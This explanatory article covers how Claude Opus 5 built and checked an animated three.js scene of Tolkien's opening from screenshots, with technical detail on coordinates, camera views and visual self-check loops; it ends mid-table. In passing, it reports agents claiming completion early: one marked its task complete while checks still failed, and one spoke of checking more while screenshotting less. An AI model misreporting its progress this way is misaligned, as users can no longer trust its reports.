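# How Claude Opus 5 checked its own 3D scene through screenshots in Karpathy's Middle-earth test

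## What Karpathy asked Claude Opus 5 to build, and what it made

A language model can now run the code it writes, look at the result and revise it before handing it over. This works fairly well for ordinary software, because the model can read whether a test passed or failed. Animation is harder to check, because a 3D scene can run without any error message even when a window hangs in mid-air beside its wall.

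In August 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small experiment that ran into this difficulty. He gave Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, the opening of J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and asked for an animated 3D scene that runs in a web browser. The model placed and animated everything itself, but it could inspect the moving result only through screenshots, and the finished scene had visible faults.

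Karpathy co-founded OpenAI, led AI work at Tesla and later ran an education startup, Eureka Labs. The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* reports that he has worked at Anthropic since May 2026 on pre-training, the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. He was therefore testing his employer's product, about a week after its release. Most of what is known about the test comes from his post on X, published on Saturday 1 August 2026 (2 August in some time zones).

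### The request and the budget

Karpathy says he gave Claude Opus 5 the novel's first paragraph and a budget of one million tokens (about $10), and asked it to render the text in three.js.

A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and it is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. Images use tokens too, so a screenshot that the model looks at normally comes out of the same allowance as its code. AI companies charge by the token, and several times more for what a model writes than for what it reads. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, listed Anthropic's Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If Opus 5 kept the older Opus prices of $5 and $25, then $10 for a million tokens is consistent with the model writing about a quarter of them and reading the rest.

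The finished code can't account for much of that. At something like ten tokens a line, the roughly 5,500 lines that came out of the run amount to 55,000 tokens. Most of the budget presumably went on planning, on rewriting, on rereading files and on looking at pictures of the scene. (This assumes that the model used up its budget, which Karpathy's summary leaves open.)

Karpathy's scene cost ten dollars, which was little by the standards of that week. *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported on a 3D game from the same model that took 690 million tokens and $423, and on a bicycle road race that took 1.2 billion tokens and $863. The 3D game cost about forty times as much as Karpathy's scene, but its reported token count was 690 times as high. The ratios probably differ because an agent rereads the same text at every step, and only some token totals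 include that rereading. Providers also charge much less for text the model has just processed, so dollars are the safer comparison.

Three.js is a JavaScript library of ready-made code for drawing 3D graphics in a browser. A program that uses it builds objects from flat polygons, positions each one with three numbers (x, y and z), and adds lights and a camera. The library then renders the scene, which means it computes the picture the camera would see. Karpathy described Claude's scene as procedural, meaning that the code builds the shapes from instructions when it runs instead of loading models that an artist made beforehand, as film studios and game companies normally do.

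The browser shows movement by drawing the scene repeatedly, with the code shifting things slightly each time. Each drawing is a frame. The number of frames per second varies widely with the scene and the computer; Tom's Hardware's *Fable 5.2 creates an underwater world in a browser* covers a later demo that runs at 180 frames per second. A screenshot captures only one frame, so a viewer can see where a figure is standing but has to guess how it got there.

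Opus 5 worked as an agent, meaning that it repeatedly wrote code, ran it with a tool, examined the result and decided what to do next. A language model cannot do this alone because it only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its tools and instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and enforces the budget. 新智元 made the same point about that week's games, explaining that the model has to run in an agent environment before it can read and write files, execute code or look at a screenshot.

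The harness affects the result, sometimes a great deal. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dated when coding agents became dependable to November 2025, when two new models, each paired with its own harness, went from making frequent mistakes to being good enough for daily use. Some viewers of Karpathy's scene objected that demonstrations of this kind test a model and a harness together and give no way to separate the two.

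### What came back

The model worked for about two hours and produced a scene that ran. Its code generated the visuals, but the audio came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, so the sound isn't evidence of what Opus 5 can do. The Decoder reported that Karpathy also put the source code online so that others could play the scene and modify it.

People recognised the setting at once. Bag End, the home of the hobbit Bilbo Baggins, appears as a house under a dome of turf, and several viewers thought it looked very much like the one in the films. Tolkien hardly describes the outside of the house at the start of *The Lord of the Rings*. The round green door and the hole in the hill come from his earlier *The Hobbit*, and the rest of the popular image from decades of illustrations and films, so the model must have filled in the details from its training.

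Any scene of this kind requires the model to fill in details. In *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI*, Gregor Kobsik (2026) described a shooter, a submarine game, a kart racer and a Minecraft clone, each of which people had generated from a single prompt over the same few days. He pointed out that clean syntax isn't enough, because the model also has to know how things look and behave in the real world, such as how grass bends in the wind or a snowboard glides downhill, and the prompt contains none of that.

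Viewers described different kinds of faults. The most obvious was in the house, where windows floated away from the walls. A single still from the right angle would show this. Small cubes that might have been bees or butterflies also fluttered about. One viewer liked them more than anything else in the scene, and it's hard to say whether they were a fault or a simplification to be expected from a program that draws everything with polygons.

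In the novel, Bilbo's neighbours still gossip about how he vanished from the Shire sixty years earlier and unexpectedly came back. He had gone on a journey, but in the scene he fades out or teleports as if by magic, and returns the same way. One viewer called this a misreading of the text. Another thought it reasonable to take the neighbours' bafflement literally and play it for comedy, given how little the model had to go on and how dry the narrator is. A third noticed that a ring appears at the end, although the supplied text doesn't mention one, and concluded that the model was drawing on its knowledge of the whole story. That seems right, and it may also explain the magic, since Bilbo's ring makes its wearer invisible.

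The code was presumably meant to make Bilbo vanish, so even a perfect recording would have shown him vanishing on cue. If the joke is a mistake, it is one of interpretation, and unlike the problem with the windows, seeing the scene more clearly would not have fixed it.

In the printed novel, the first paragraph of the first chapter is a single sentence, in which Bilbo announces a party for his eleventy-first birthday and Hobbiton starts talking. The disappearance comes in the second paragraph, so either Karpathy pasted in a little more than he said or the model continued the story from memory. Without the exact prompt, we can't tell which happened, or how closely the model followed its instructions.

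Nobody seems to have listed all the scene's faults, though the published code would let someone do so. The complaints above are passing remarks by anonymous viewers, and they describe a model from July 2026. By late October, Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, found meaningful improvements in 3D modelling in its successor, Opus 5.5.

### Karpathy's own verdict

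Karpathy called the result "kind of janky but fun," as quoted in Benzinga's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026). He was struck that it was watchable at all, given that the model had to "place and orchestrate various polygon assets" by their coordinates and then write the code to animate them.

He opened the post with existing tests of this ability, such as drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and suggested that models were starting to outgrow them. Opus 5 had not fully outgrown the pelican test, since the first drawing Willison got from it had no wheels on the bicycle, though the second was better. Karpathy also argued that nobody would spend weeks hand-coding one paragraph of Tolkien, but language models have "all the stamina and patience in the world", and the price is low enough that one might as well ask. He imagined models making game worlds to order, with the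 user as a side character or the hero.

At the end of the post, Karpathy wrote that worlds and games expose a weakness in language models, which can't easily audit their own work because they can't perceive video or play games "efficiently and natively". Perceiving video natively would mean taking in the recording itself, with its movement and timing, whereas Opus 5 had to rely on stills. Playing would mean working the controls and responding as the scene changes. His point was that the model could look at its own work, but only in a slow and roundabout way.

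InternetUA's *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026), in Ukrainian, is the fullest press account of this part. It reports that Opus 5 checked its work through many screenshots, made several mistakes, and left the result fairly rough. Karpathy attributed this to abilities that are still unfinished, naming multimodality (working with images, sound and video as well as text) and game play. The translation isn't reliable in every detail, and it renders "three js" as three JavaScript versions of the text, but 新智元 independently reports the screenshots and repeated mistakes.

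The accounts differ on when the mistakes happened. According to the Chinese report, the model made several mistakes along the way, which could mean that it noticed and fixed them. In the Ukrainian account, the errors stayed in the final scene. The Decoder also gave a cause, reporting that the reliance on screenshots "led to errors". Karpathy was in a position to know, if he followed the run as it happened. But he gave the explanation in a sentence or two, without an example of an error that a screenshot had hidden. Testing it would require measured studies of how agents check movement.

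Karpathy's job at Anthropic led some viewers to distrust the whole post, and a few dismissed it as marketing. His job is a fair reason to discount his enthusiasm about cheap custom worlds, but less reason to doubt his account of the weakness, which does not help his employer. Other people who build such scenes have met the same obstacle. One described an agent running on another company's model, Qwen 3.6, that could make a video of its own 3D scene with a standard conversion tool but could not watch it, and had to go back to screenshots.

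### What Karpathy did not publish

Karpathy summarised his request without giving its exact wording, and viewers who wanted to try it on other models couldn't find the prompt. One person got a comparable or better Tolkien scene from the idea alone, which suggests that the wording contained no special trick. Another gave Opus 5 the first page and a half of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*; the model declined to use the text verbatim, on copyright grounds, but still produced a scene. These attempts only loosely imitated Karpathy's test, so they can't show how the original run went. Sharing a prompt was not unusual. Matt Shumer, an AI investor whose browser shooter set off much of that week's excitement, put his three-paragraph prompt on GitHub.

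The lack of information about the harness is a bigger gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described its own set-up for a test in which the older Opus 4.6 wrote simplified versions of two existing games, one of them Slay the Spire. A simple harness let the model take one action after another, with internet access and 60 million tokens in total for the run. The model could hold 64,000 tokens in view at once, and the harness summarised earlier work whenever that space was three-quarters full. A METR researcher then played each game for about two hours and found many missing or broken features, though both games were mostly playable.

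There is no comparable public description of Karpathy's test, so it is unclear how large the screenshots were, whether the model could choose the camera angle and when to take them, and whether it had standing instructions to check its work. It is also unclear why the run ended after two hours. The model may have judged the scene finished, or it may have run out of tokens.

The most useful missing item is a log of each command the model issued and each image it received, since the source code preserves only the end of the process. A log might show why the windows were left floating. The model may never have pointed a camera at that side of the house. It may have had a clear picture of the windows and overlooked the gap, as in a game Willison describes, where the agent reviewed screenshots as it worked and still left a giant eyeball hovering over every raccoon's head. It may have noticed the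 gap, tried to close it and failed. Or it may have noticed, fixed something else and stopped. One developer complained of this last habit in Opus, saying it would find a single bug in a game, fix it and end the session.

The model lacked the picture it needed only in the first of these cases, and another screenshot would have provided it. The final code has the same windows in the same place in all four cases, so outsiders can't tell from the published scene which of its errors the screenshots didn't show.

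## Placing and animating objects by coordinates

Before it could take a screenshot, Opus 5 had to specify the size and position of every object in numbers. A person using a 3D editor could drag a window onto a wall and see whether it fitted, but Opus 5 had to give the window a coordinate that matched the front of the wall.

The first step is to make the shapes. Three.js supplies boxes, spheres and cylinders, and the code computes the points and surfaces of any other shape. To make an eight-sided door, the code places a corner every 45 degrees around a circle, copies the ring a little further back for thickness, and fills in flat faces between the corners. With 32 corners, the door looks round. A hill can be a grid of points whose heights come from a formula. Everything standing on the hill needs its height from the same formula. If the model later flattens the hill without lowering the fence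 on it, the fence floats above the ground.

*WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) tested something close to this stage on its own. Five models each wrote a floating island in three.js with ten regions, such as a desert, a jungle and a volcano. The prompt gave relations between the regions (the forest is in front of the mountains, the volcano is away from the desert) but no coordinates, and the models saw error messages but never a picture. They scored between 13 and 18 out of 20 for placement. Even in the best world overall, by Claude Fable 5.1, the highlands were lower than the jungle and the desert bordered the river delta. The scores are approximate because another model worked out the layouts by reading the code. When Bakshi compared that model's readings with the actual maps of four worlds, they were right for 61 of 76 pairs of regions, and most of the errors were missed borders.

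### Parents, children and floating windows

Three.js keeps its objects in a tree, the scene graph, and stores each object's position relative to its parent. If the code moves a car, the wheels move with it, because they are the car's children. To find a child's position in the world, the library multiplies the child's position by the parent's scale, applies the parent's rotation and adds the parent's position. It repeats this for each ancestor.

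Suppose a house stands at (10, 0, -4), where the numbers are x (right), y (up) and z (forward). Its front wall is a child of the house at (0, 1.5, 3), and a window is a child of the wall at (1, 0.5, 0.1), slightly in front of the surface. Nothing is rotated or scaled, so the positions add up and the window's world position is (11, 2, -0.9). Now suppose the model worked out the window's position from the centre of the house, which gives (1, 2, 3.1), but still attached it to the wall. The wall's offset is then counted twice, and the window ends up at (11, 3.5, 2.1), floating in front of the wall, 1.5 units too high and 3 units too far forward.

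A parent object's scale also multiplies its children's sizes and their distances from it. In an example from the *Scene Graph* page of the three.js manual, the sun is a sphere enlarged five times and the earth is 10 units away. Making the earth the sun's child makes it five times as large and moves it to 50 units away. The fix is to attach both to an invisible node with no size of its own. The same mistake is easy to make with walls, because an easy way to build one is to stretch a one-unit cube to 6 wide, 3 high and 0.2 thick. A window attached to that wall at (1, 0.5, 0.1) is six times too wide and lands six units to the right of the wall's centre, which is three units past the wall's edge.

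According to three.js' *Object3D*, the reference page for scene objects, an object's position is relative to its parent, but the function that turns an object to face a point expects that point in world coordinates. One way to give an object a new parent keeps the object's numbers, so the object may jump. The other rewrites the numbers to keep the object in place, but it doesn't support unevenly stretched objects, so it can't be relied on for the wall above.

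Any of these slips could have produced the floating windows in Karpathy's scene, though so could a plain wrong number.

An object's placement also depends on which of its points the coordinates refer to. In teaching notes from Wellesley College, a snowman made of three spheres has its origin at the base, so the bottom sphere is raised by its own radius. The snowman then stands on the ground when its vertical coordinate is zero. If the origin were at the center of the bottom sphere, the same coordinate would put half of that sphere underground.

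The library adds and multiplies exactly, but the model still has to choose the numbers, and it gets worse at this as the chain of relations grows. *R³L* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) had language models arrange furniture from descriptions and asked two people to mark the misplaced pieces. Without the paper's corrections, 14.8% of the objects one step from the root of the chain were misplaced, compared with 47.6% of those five or more steps away. In one case the model correctly put a games console in front of some arcade machines, then got the direction of "in front of the console" wrong and put the bar stools behind it. The full method reduced the error rates to 3.5% and 12.3%, partly by treating a table and its chairs as one rigid unit, much as a sensible scene graph does.

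### What the camera can see

The model has to choose the camera's position and direction so that the right things are in the picture. One viewer of Karpathy's scene posed a puzzle about this. If a camera at (-2, 3, 5) looks along the direction (2, 1, -1), which is in front, an object at (4, 5, -8) or one at (6, 4, 3)?

Subtracting the camera's position from an object's position gives the object's offset from the camera. The dot product of that offset and the view direction, (2, 1, -1), is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the direction's length, √6 or about 2.449, gives the object's depth, which is its distance forward from the camera. Depth divided by straight-line distance is the cosine of the angle between the object and the middle of the view.

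| | Object at (4, 5, -8) | Object at (6, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Offset from the camera | (6, 2, -13) | (8, 1, -2) |
| Dot product with (2, 1, -1) | 12 + 2 + 13 = 27 | 16 + 1 + 2 = 19 |
| Depth | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| Straight-line distance | 14.5 | 8.3 |
| Angle off the view axis | about 40° | about 21° |

Both depths are positive, so both objects are in front of the camera. The second is nearer. If the camera's field of view is a cone extending 25 degrees from its axis, only the second object is inside it.

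A real picture is a rectangle, though, so whether an object is in view depends on the picture's shape. three.js' *PerspectiveCamera* defaults to a square frame and a view of 50 degrees from top to bottom, or 25 degrees above and below centre. In a widescreen window (16:9), the same camera covers almost 40 degrees to each side. The first object is about 39 degrees to the left and 14 degrees down, so its centre is just inside the left edge of a widescreen picture but outside a square one. A model that took its screenshots in one window shape could easily be wrong about what a visitor sees in another.

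The viewer who posed the puzzle pointed out that people would struggle with it too. Another replied that nobody building a game keeps loose coordinates in their head, because they place objects relative to one another. That works for furniture, but aiming the camera eventually requires someone to work with coordinates. An agent can also use a short script to do the calculation correctly every time.

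Lights need positions as well, and when shadows are on, a lamp inside a solid box lights nothing outside it. Shadows are off by default in three.js, so objects neither cast nor receive them until the code enables them. Without a shadow under its feet, a figure standing exactly on the ground can look as if it is hovering.

### Making a leg swing

To animate an object, the code usually calculates the object's position or angle for each frame from the number of seconds since the start. In the three.js manual, one target bobs up and down because its height is 4 sin(2t), where t is the time in seconds. A simple leg whose angle is 0.5 sin(4t) radians swings about 29 degrees forward and 29 degrees back every 1.6 seconds.

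By default, a box in three.js turns about its own centre. A leg 0.9 units long would therefore turn about its middle, and its top would be 0.22 units away from the hip at the end of each swing. The usual fix is to put an invisible node at the hip and attach the leg with its centre 0.45 units below, so that turning the node swings the leg from the top. If the node turns about the wrong axis, the character kicks sideways.

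The second leg needs the same formula shifted by half a cycle. Without the shift, both legs swing forward together and the character seems to hop. This error may not be visible in a single still, because the legs also line up once per step in a normal walk.

Sliding feet are harder to fix, because no single number is wrong. With the leg above, the foot goes from 0.43 units ahead of the hip to 0.43 behind it in 0.79 seconds, so the body should move at about 1.1 units per second to match the stride. That speed is right on average, but the sine swings the foot at a varying speed, so the foot slides for nearly all of the stride. Halfway through the step, it moves backwards at 1.8 units per second relative to the body, so it skids back over the ground at 0.7. At either end of the swing it briefly stops relative to the body, which drags it forward at 1.1. A straight leg also lifts the foot 0.11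 units off the ground at both ends.

Animators avoid this by first deciding where each foot lands, then computing the joint angles that keep it there while the body passes over it. *DyCraft* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave this advice to agents running on GPT-6 Astra that were making minute-long films in the 3D program Blender. Without guidance, the agents nearly always scripted movement directly, and their objects fell at a constant speed instead of accelerating.

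Wheels can slide too. In the manual's demonstration, the code turns a tank's wheels at 3 radians per second and sets the tank's speed separately. The wheels roll without sliding only if the tank moves three wheel radii per second.

### Checks that need no picture

An agent can catch many of these faults by calculation. The simplest check is whether an object exists. In *Vibe Coding Reality* (2026), a system for building augmented-reality applications, the agent receives the running program's scene graph, with every object's name and world position. This is better evidence of what exists than the source code. Bakshi disabled five features of a finished world but left their code in the file. A judge that only read the code still gave full marks to four of them, including cacti whose function never ran. The cacti would have been missing from a list of objects in the running scene.

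A script can check an object's size and position by putting a box around it. three.js's *Box3* stores the box as two corners, which hold the lowest and highest x, y and z. If the lowest y is below the ground, part of the object is too. If two boxes overlap on all three axes, the objects may be colliding. A script can also use the boxes to compare sizes. The giant eyeball on Willison's raccoon was four times the size of its body, so one line of code comparing the two would have caught it if someone had thought to set a limit. Willison got it fixed by asking why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them.

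Boxes are crude, however. In an example from *LiteReality-Agent* (2026), a chair pushed under a table overlaps the table's box without touching the table. More exact tests use the surfaces themselves. *ReWorldBench* (2026) sends imaginary rays from an object to see what supports it, and can test each foot separately to detect when one is on the floor and three are in the air. *WorldAgent* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces support through a chain of contacts down to the ground. It also checks whether solid objects pass through each other, even where the camera can't see the overlap.

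A floating window needs a slightly different test, because windows don't rest on the ground and LiteReality-Agent exempts structural attachments from its gravity check. *SimWorlds* (2026) has two rules that fit better. If the plan specifies that two parts touch, the program measures whether they do, and the pieces of a single object should normally form one connected whole. Either rule could have flagged the windows on Bag End without a screenshot, though the first would have worked only if the plan had specified that windows touch walls. Karpathy published nothing that shows whether Opus 5 ran checks of this kind.

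Scripts can also check whether an object is in view. three.js' *Frustum*, named after the cut-off pyramid of space that a camera sees, has functions that check whether a point or a box is inside it. The box test can give false positives but not false negatives. Neither test accounts for objects in the way, so the agent needs to cast a ray from the camera to check whether a wall hides the object. *LEGO-Anything* (2026) goes further and computes where an object's centre falls in the picture, how much space the object takes up and which objects are nearer. It discards these results whenever the scene changes, which seems wise because an agent that moves a house to fix one fault can easily cause another.

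For moving scenes, the agent repeats the tests at many moments. *Cutscene Agent* (2026) does this for collisions at sampled points along the timeline. Sliding feet are also easy to measure, because a foot on the ground should keep the same world position from one frame to the next.

For faults like these, numbers are more reliable than pictures. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026) argues that a judge looking at screenshots can't reliably recover exact coordinates, speeds or collisions, so it reads them from the running program. The films by Tan and colleagues suggest that such checks can make a large difference. An ordinary GPT-6 Astra agent, with written quality standards but without their tools, made 24 films in which a moving object passed through something in 80.1% of frames and floated in 15.7%. With the full system, which checked every frame, the figures fell to 13.0% and 2.7%. The checks don't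 explain the whole drop, because the system also planned the scenes in more detail and supplied better modelling and animation tools. It also repaired the same faults that the score counts. But the improvement was visible to people who compared the films without seeing those numbers. They found the full system's films more physically plausible about 70% of the time.

A scene can pass all these tests and still look wrong. A calculation can confirm that a hobbit's head is within a set limit, such as a quarter of his height, but not that he looks like a hobbit. A character can be inside the frame, unobstructed and large enough, and still be hard to make out because his green coat is in front of a green hill. A program can measure the brightness of a rendered image, which is one of the checks in LEGO-Anything, but the model has to look at the image to judge whether the lighting suits a summer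 afternoon in the Shire.

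## Checking the scene with still images

To judge how the scene looks, the model takes a screenshot of the running program, looks for faults, edits the code and takes another screenshot. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026), say this loop defines current systems that turn pictures into code.

*The Making of The Odyssey* quotes a model checking its work through still images. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, made a 90-second film out of text characters in 125 minutes for $6.75, which is close to the time and cost of Karpathy's run. After the first picture, the model wrote that the title had turned into uniform blobs. After the second, it identified a cause, which was that an effect meant to darken the edges of the frame was also dimming the text. Its later notes still listed the title among the remaining faults, and the dimmed text came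 up again before the model stopped patching and revised the whole film. Because the page is a celebration of the film, with quotes chosen to suit, we can't tell from it how many faults the model missed.

### The loop, step by step

*Operation Blackout* (2026), a three.js shooter written by AI agents, comes with a capture tool that handles most of the steps below.

1. **Build the program.** Some projects need a build step that turns the source files into something a browser can run. If it fails, the loop should stop here.
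2. **Load it in a headless browser.** This is a browser without a visible window, which a script controls, often through a tool called Playwright. The script should check that the browser is using the graphics chip, because slower software rendering can change how the scene looks.
3. **Wait until the scene is ready.** A fixed pause may be too short. It is safer for the program to set a flag once it has built its objects and drawn a frame. The script also needs a time limit, or one frozen page can hold up the whole run.
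4. **Stop the clock.** The script turns off the animation loop, sets the scene to a chosen second and draws one frame. If smoke or falling objects depend on earlier frames, it has to advance the scene from the start in equal steps.
5. **Fix the random seed.** A seed is the starting number from which a program generates its random numbers. JavaScript's built-in random function doesn't accept one, so the code needs its own generator. Otherwise the trees may stand somewhere else in every picture, and the model can't tell whether its edit moved them.
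6. **Choose a camera and a moment, and capture.** The script saves the picture with a record of which version of the code produced it.
7. **Inspect, edit and capture again** from the same camera at the same second.

Small differences in the set-up can look like faults in the code. *Bowerbird* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that build websites, found that a different font configuration was enough to change the height of a page. With the browser, fonts and rules for waiting held constant, two separate captures of 20 page views matched pixel for pixel.

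Repeatable pictures also save money. If nothing in a view has changed, the old and new pictures should be almost identical. A script can check that, so the model only has to look at the views that changed.

### Choosing the picture

The model has to check the view from the film's camera because the audience will see it, but depth errors are hard to spot from there. Suppose a window one unit wide floats half a unit in front of its wall, and the camera faces the wall from 10 units away. With three.js's default 50-degree view and a picture 1,080 pixels high, the window is about 122 pixels wide, compared with 116 if it were on the wall, and that difference is easy to miss. From the side at the same distance, the gap between the window and the wall is 58 pixels wide.

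This is a reason to add inspection cameras beside an object, above it or close up. They may also reveal faults that no viewer will ever see, and an agent can waste effort on those. Their positions should be set relative to the objects they inspect, because a camera at fixed coordinates may end up inside a hill when the landscape changes. *Operation Blackout* places its cameras relative to players' starting points. It also casts rays around the camera to check whether it is inside a solid object, and takes no picture if it is.

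Image size affects both detail and token use. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to sending images to its models, Claude processes an image in squares of 28 by 28 pixels, and each square uses one token. The total is the width divided by 28, rounded up, times the height divided by 28, rounded up. A 1920×1080 screenshot uses 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens.

Larger screenshots stop helping once they exceed the model's image limits. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude shrinks an image until it is within the limits for side length and tokens. For Opus 5 these are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens, so a 3840×2160 screenshot is reduced to 2576×1449. A 1280×720 crop from the original keeps all its pixels, so the model sees the house about one and a half times as large and uses 1,196 tokens, a quarter of the number for the whole frame. The whole frame is still necessary for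 checking composition and noticing that something is missing.

A contact sheet tiles several reduced pictures into one image. Nine views of 640×360 pixels fit in a 1920×1080 sheet and use 2,691 tokens, the same number as if the agent sent the nine small pictures separately. The sheet uses fewer tokens than nine full-size screenshots only because the pictures have less detail, but it also lets the model compare the views in one step. It is good for finding a view that is black or missing its house. But a 12-pixel gap beside a window shrinks to four pixels, which the model could easily miss.

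In *WebCoder*, which describes an agent trained to build websites, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) firmly favour crops for detailed work. When the agent has to reproduce a design, they instruct it to crop each section from both the design and its own screenshot and to look at the two crops. They warn that a full-page picture isn't enough, and they forbid the agent to substitute average colours or text recognition for looking.

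### Old pictures and blank pages

The screenshot may not show the current program. If a build fails, the previous screenshot can still be on the disk. The agent opens it, sees the fault it has just tried to fix, and changes code that may already have been right.

The self-check instructions from Dou and colleagues give their agent one command that builds the project, opens it, takes a screenshot and writes a small file of measurements. If the build returns an error code, the agent should treat the screenshot as out of date. If the page's text length is zero, the page never appeared, almost always because of a syntax error, and the agent should read the build log. The list of broken images must also be empty.

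The text test would not work on Karpathy's scene, because three.js draws into a canvas, which the browser treats as a single rectangle with no text. A good scene could have a text length of zero and fail, while a black canvas with a title over it would pass. A better test would read the number of triangles three.js has just drawn and check whether nearly all the pixels are the same colour. *Operation Blackout* grades each frame on twelve such measurements, including the share of the image covered by flat, untextured blocks. Its documentation calls them "a floor, not a certificate", which seems right. The tests can also be wrong themselves, as happened when five views failed the colour test at once.

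Sometimes a model tries to view an image but never receives it. In one training run that Dou and colleagues describe, the agent cropped the design it was meant to copy, opened the crop twice, then made a larger crop and opened that twice. Each time, the harness returned a notice that it had omitted the image. The finished page still contained placeholder content and received a reward of 0.031 out of 1.

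They also found that an agent's talk about checking is weak evidence that it checks. During a bad period in training, the share of runs in which the agent took a screenshot on design-copying tasks fell from 79.8% to 66.9%, while the word "check" became about 40% more common in its writing. Counting the images an agent received is a better way to tell whether it looked at its work.

The training rewards the finished product. A separate program builds and opens the page, then scores it against a checklist that the agent can't see. A page that doesn't build or appear gets zero. Within a run, the stretches of work that brought the page closer to its requirements get more of the credit. Dou and colleagues tested the agent on their own 40 website projects, which had 188 requirements in total. It scored 72.8 for requirements fully met, compared with 64.8 for the same model before this training and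 65.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. All the models had the same tools and prompts, so the gain came from the training and is little evidence of the value of the self-check instructions. Those instructions are worth including because they take little effort and catch errors that would make every later judgement worthless.

### Fixes that break something else

A current, correctly taken picture may still not show damage from the latest edit if that damage is only visible from another view. This happens easily in a 3D scene. If one function builds every hobbit hole, moving the windows on Bag End also moves them on the neighbours' houses. A lamp that brightens the party may also wash out the sky.

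Sun and colleagues measured how often an edit to a website breaks something that had worked. They replayed the edits from runs by Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from Alibaba, one at a time. Once the site was running, they repeated the visual and functional checks after every edit and counted the checks that had passed before and now failed. The table covers only runs that ended in an acceptable site.

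| Type of site | Edits that broke a passing check | Share of those with no new error message |
|---|---|---|
| Static page | 7.8% | 71.4% |
| Interactive site | 12.6% | 78.2% |
| Full-stack site (with a server and stored data) | 18.9% | 84.7% |

Among the successful full-stack runs, 62.8% included at least one such edit. Rewriting a whole file was especially risky at this stage and broke something 31.6% of the time. Some of the visual breakages may not be real, since a model judged them and its agreement with human annotators was good but imperfect (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). Even so, the rates are too high to ignore, and error messages would have missed most of the breakages.

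In one run, the agent built a product page with 24 checks. At step 19 it rewrote the stylesheet and broke a navigation bar it had finished at step 3. At step 23 it renamed an element that an animation script looked up by name, and the animation stopped without an error. The agent repaired the bar at step 31 and the animation at step 38. Between those two repairs, with 18 of the 24 checks passing, it marked its last task as complete but kept working.

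Sun and colleagues used these measurements to train a smaller model. They rewarded edits that passed new checks and penalised edits that broke old ones, along with every turn and token used. They also derived six rules for the agent by comparing good and bad stretches of work. One is to screenshot the page, compare it with the design, fix what differs and stop after a few focused rounds. They trained the model on runs that followed the rules, then trained it further without the rules. It scored 78.2 on a website benchmark, compared with 65.8 for a version trained only on final results. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.2 on the same benchmark, including 90.1 on static pages, so it is evidently good at reproducing a flat page from a picture.

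The original small model viewed the page after its last edit in only 10.6% of runs, compared with 68.4% for the trained model. More looking isn't always better, though. After the first stage of training, the model went through four or more rounds of screenshots and edits in 67.9% of runs. After the second stage, that fell to 34.7%, while the score rose from 70.4 to 78.2. The training changed other habits at the same time, so the higher score can't be attributed to the fall in screenshots, but the fall clearly did no great harm.

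The practical way to check a 3D scene is to keep a fixed set of views and capture all of them after every edit that could affect more than one object. The final capture has to come after the last edit.

### Measuring the difference

So far the model has had to spot the faults by eye. *LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives part of that job to software. The system turns a target screenshot of a web page into a structured description of each element's position, size, text and colours, how the elements are grouped and how each group is laid out. After the agent's code has run, the system makes the same kind of description of the current page from the browser's own records. It matches the elements in the two descriptions and lists the differences, such as a wrong font size, with the current value, the target value and the likely place in the code.

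The overall gains were modest. With GPT-5.2 and the same number of model calls for each, the system scored 93.6 out of 100 for similarity to the target on one set of pages, and an agent that worked from screenshots scored 91.8. On a harder set, they scored 83.2 and 81.2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.2 and 83.4 on the two sets in a single attempt without the system, so using a better model helped about as much as using the system.

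Xiao and colleagues ran a smaller test that shows more clearly where the gain comes from. They gave GPT-5.2 different kinds of feedback on the same flawed pages, with one round to repair them.

| Feedback | Differences repaired | New faulty elements per page | Similarity to target (91.2 before repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 34.0% | 14.6 | 91.6 |
| Both descriptions, no list of differences | 11.8% | 2.4 | 90.0 |
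| Both descriptions and the list | 46.3% | 4.9 | 91.9 |
| The same, with places in the code | 53.8% | 5.1 | 93.1 |

The second row is surprising because the model had every number it needed, yet it repaired little and made the pages slightly worse overall. It needed software to do the subtraction. The repair rate favours the system because it counts differences as the system defines them, but the similarity score doesn't depend on those definitions and shows the same pattern.

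The method needs a target picture and a browser that can report where everything is. A browser can't report the objects inside a canvas, but Three.js could, since its scene graph lists them. Karpathy's task gave Opus 5 a passage of prose and no picture of the finished Shire to subtract from its own screenshots.

An agent can partly make up for this. Before it builds, it can write down measurable relations, such as windows touching walls, and test them as described in the previous section. It can also keep a screenshot it judged good and use it as a target for everything it didn't mean to change. Neither helps if the first version was wrong in a way the model didn't recognise. On the 20 projects that started from a written specification, Dou and colleagues' agent improved from 57.2 to 70.0, so a target picture isn't essential for progress. But unlike Tolkien's paragraph, those specifications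 set out requirements that someone could test one by one.

### How many screenshots the budget could buy

What follows is a rough estimate for Karpathy's million tokens.

At the earlier guess of ten tokens a line, the finished code would be 55,000 tokens. The lines in *Operation Blackout* average about 39 characters, and code usually has three or four characters per token, so 5,500 lines would be 54,000 to 72,000 tokens. A middle value of 65,000 leaves 935,000 tokens.

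Opus 5 is one of the models for which Anthropic allows high-resolution images. The last column of the table assumes that the whole budget, apart from the code, goes to images. That is impossible in practice because the model also has to plan, rewrite and read. Half the budget is a more reasonable upper limit.

| Picture | Tokens each | Number for half the budget | Number for everything except the code |
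|---|---|---|---|
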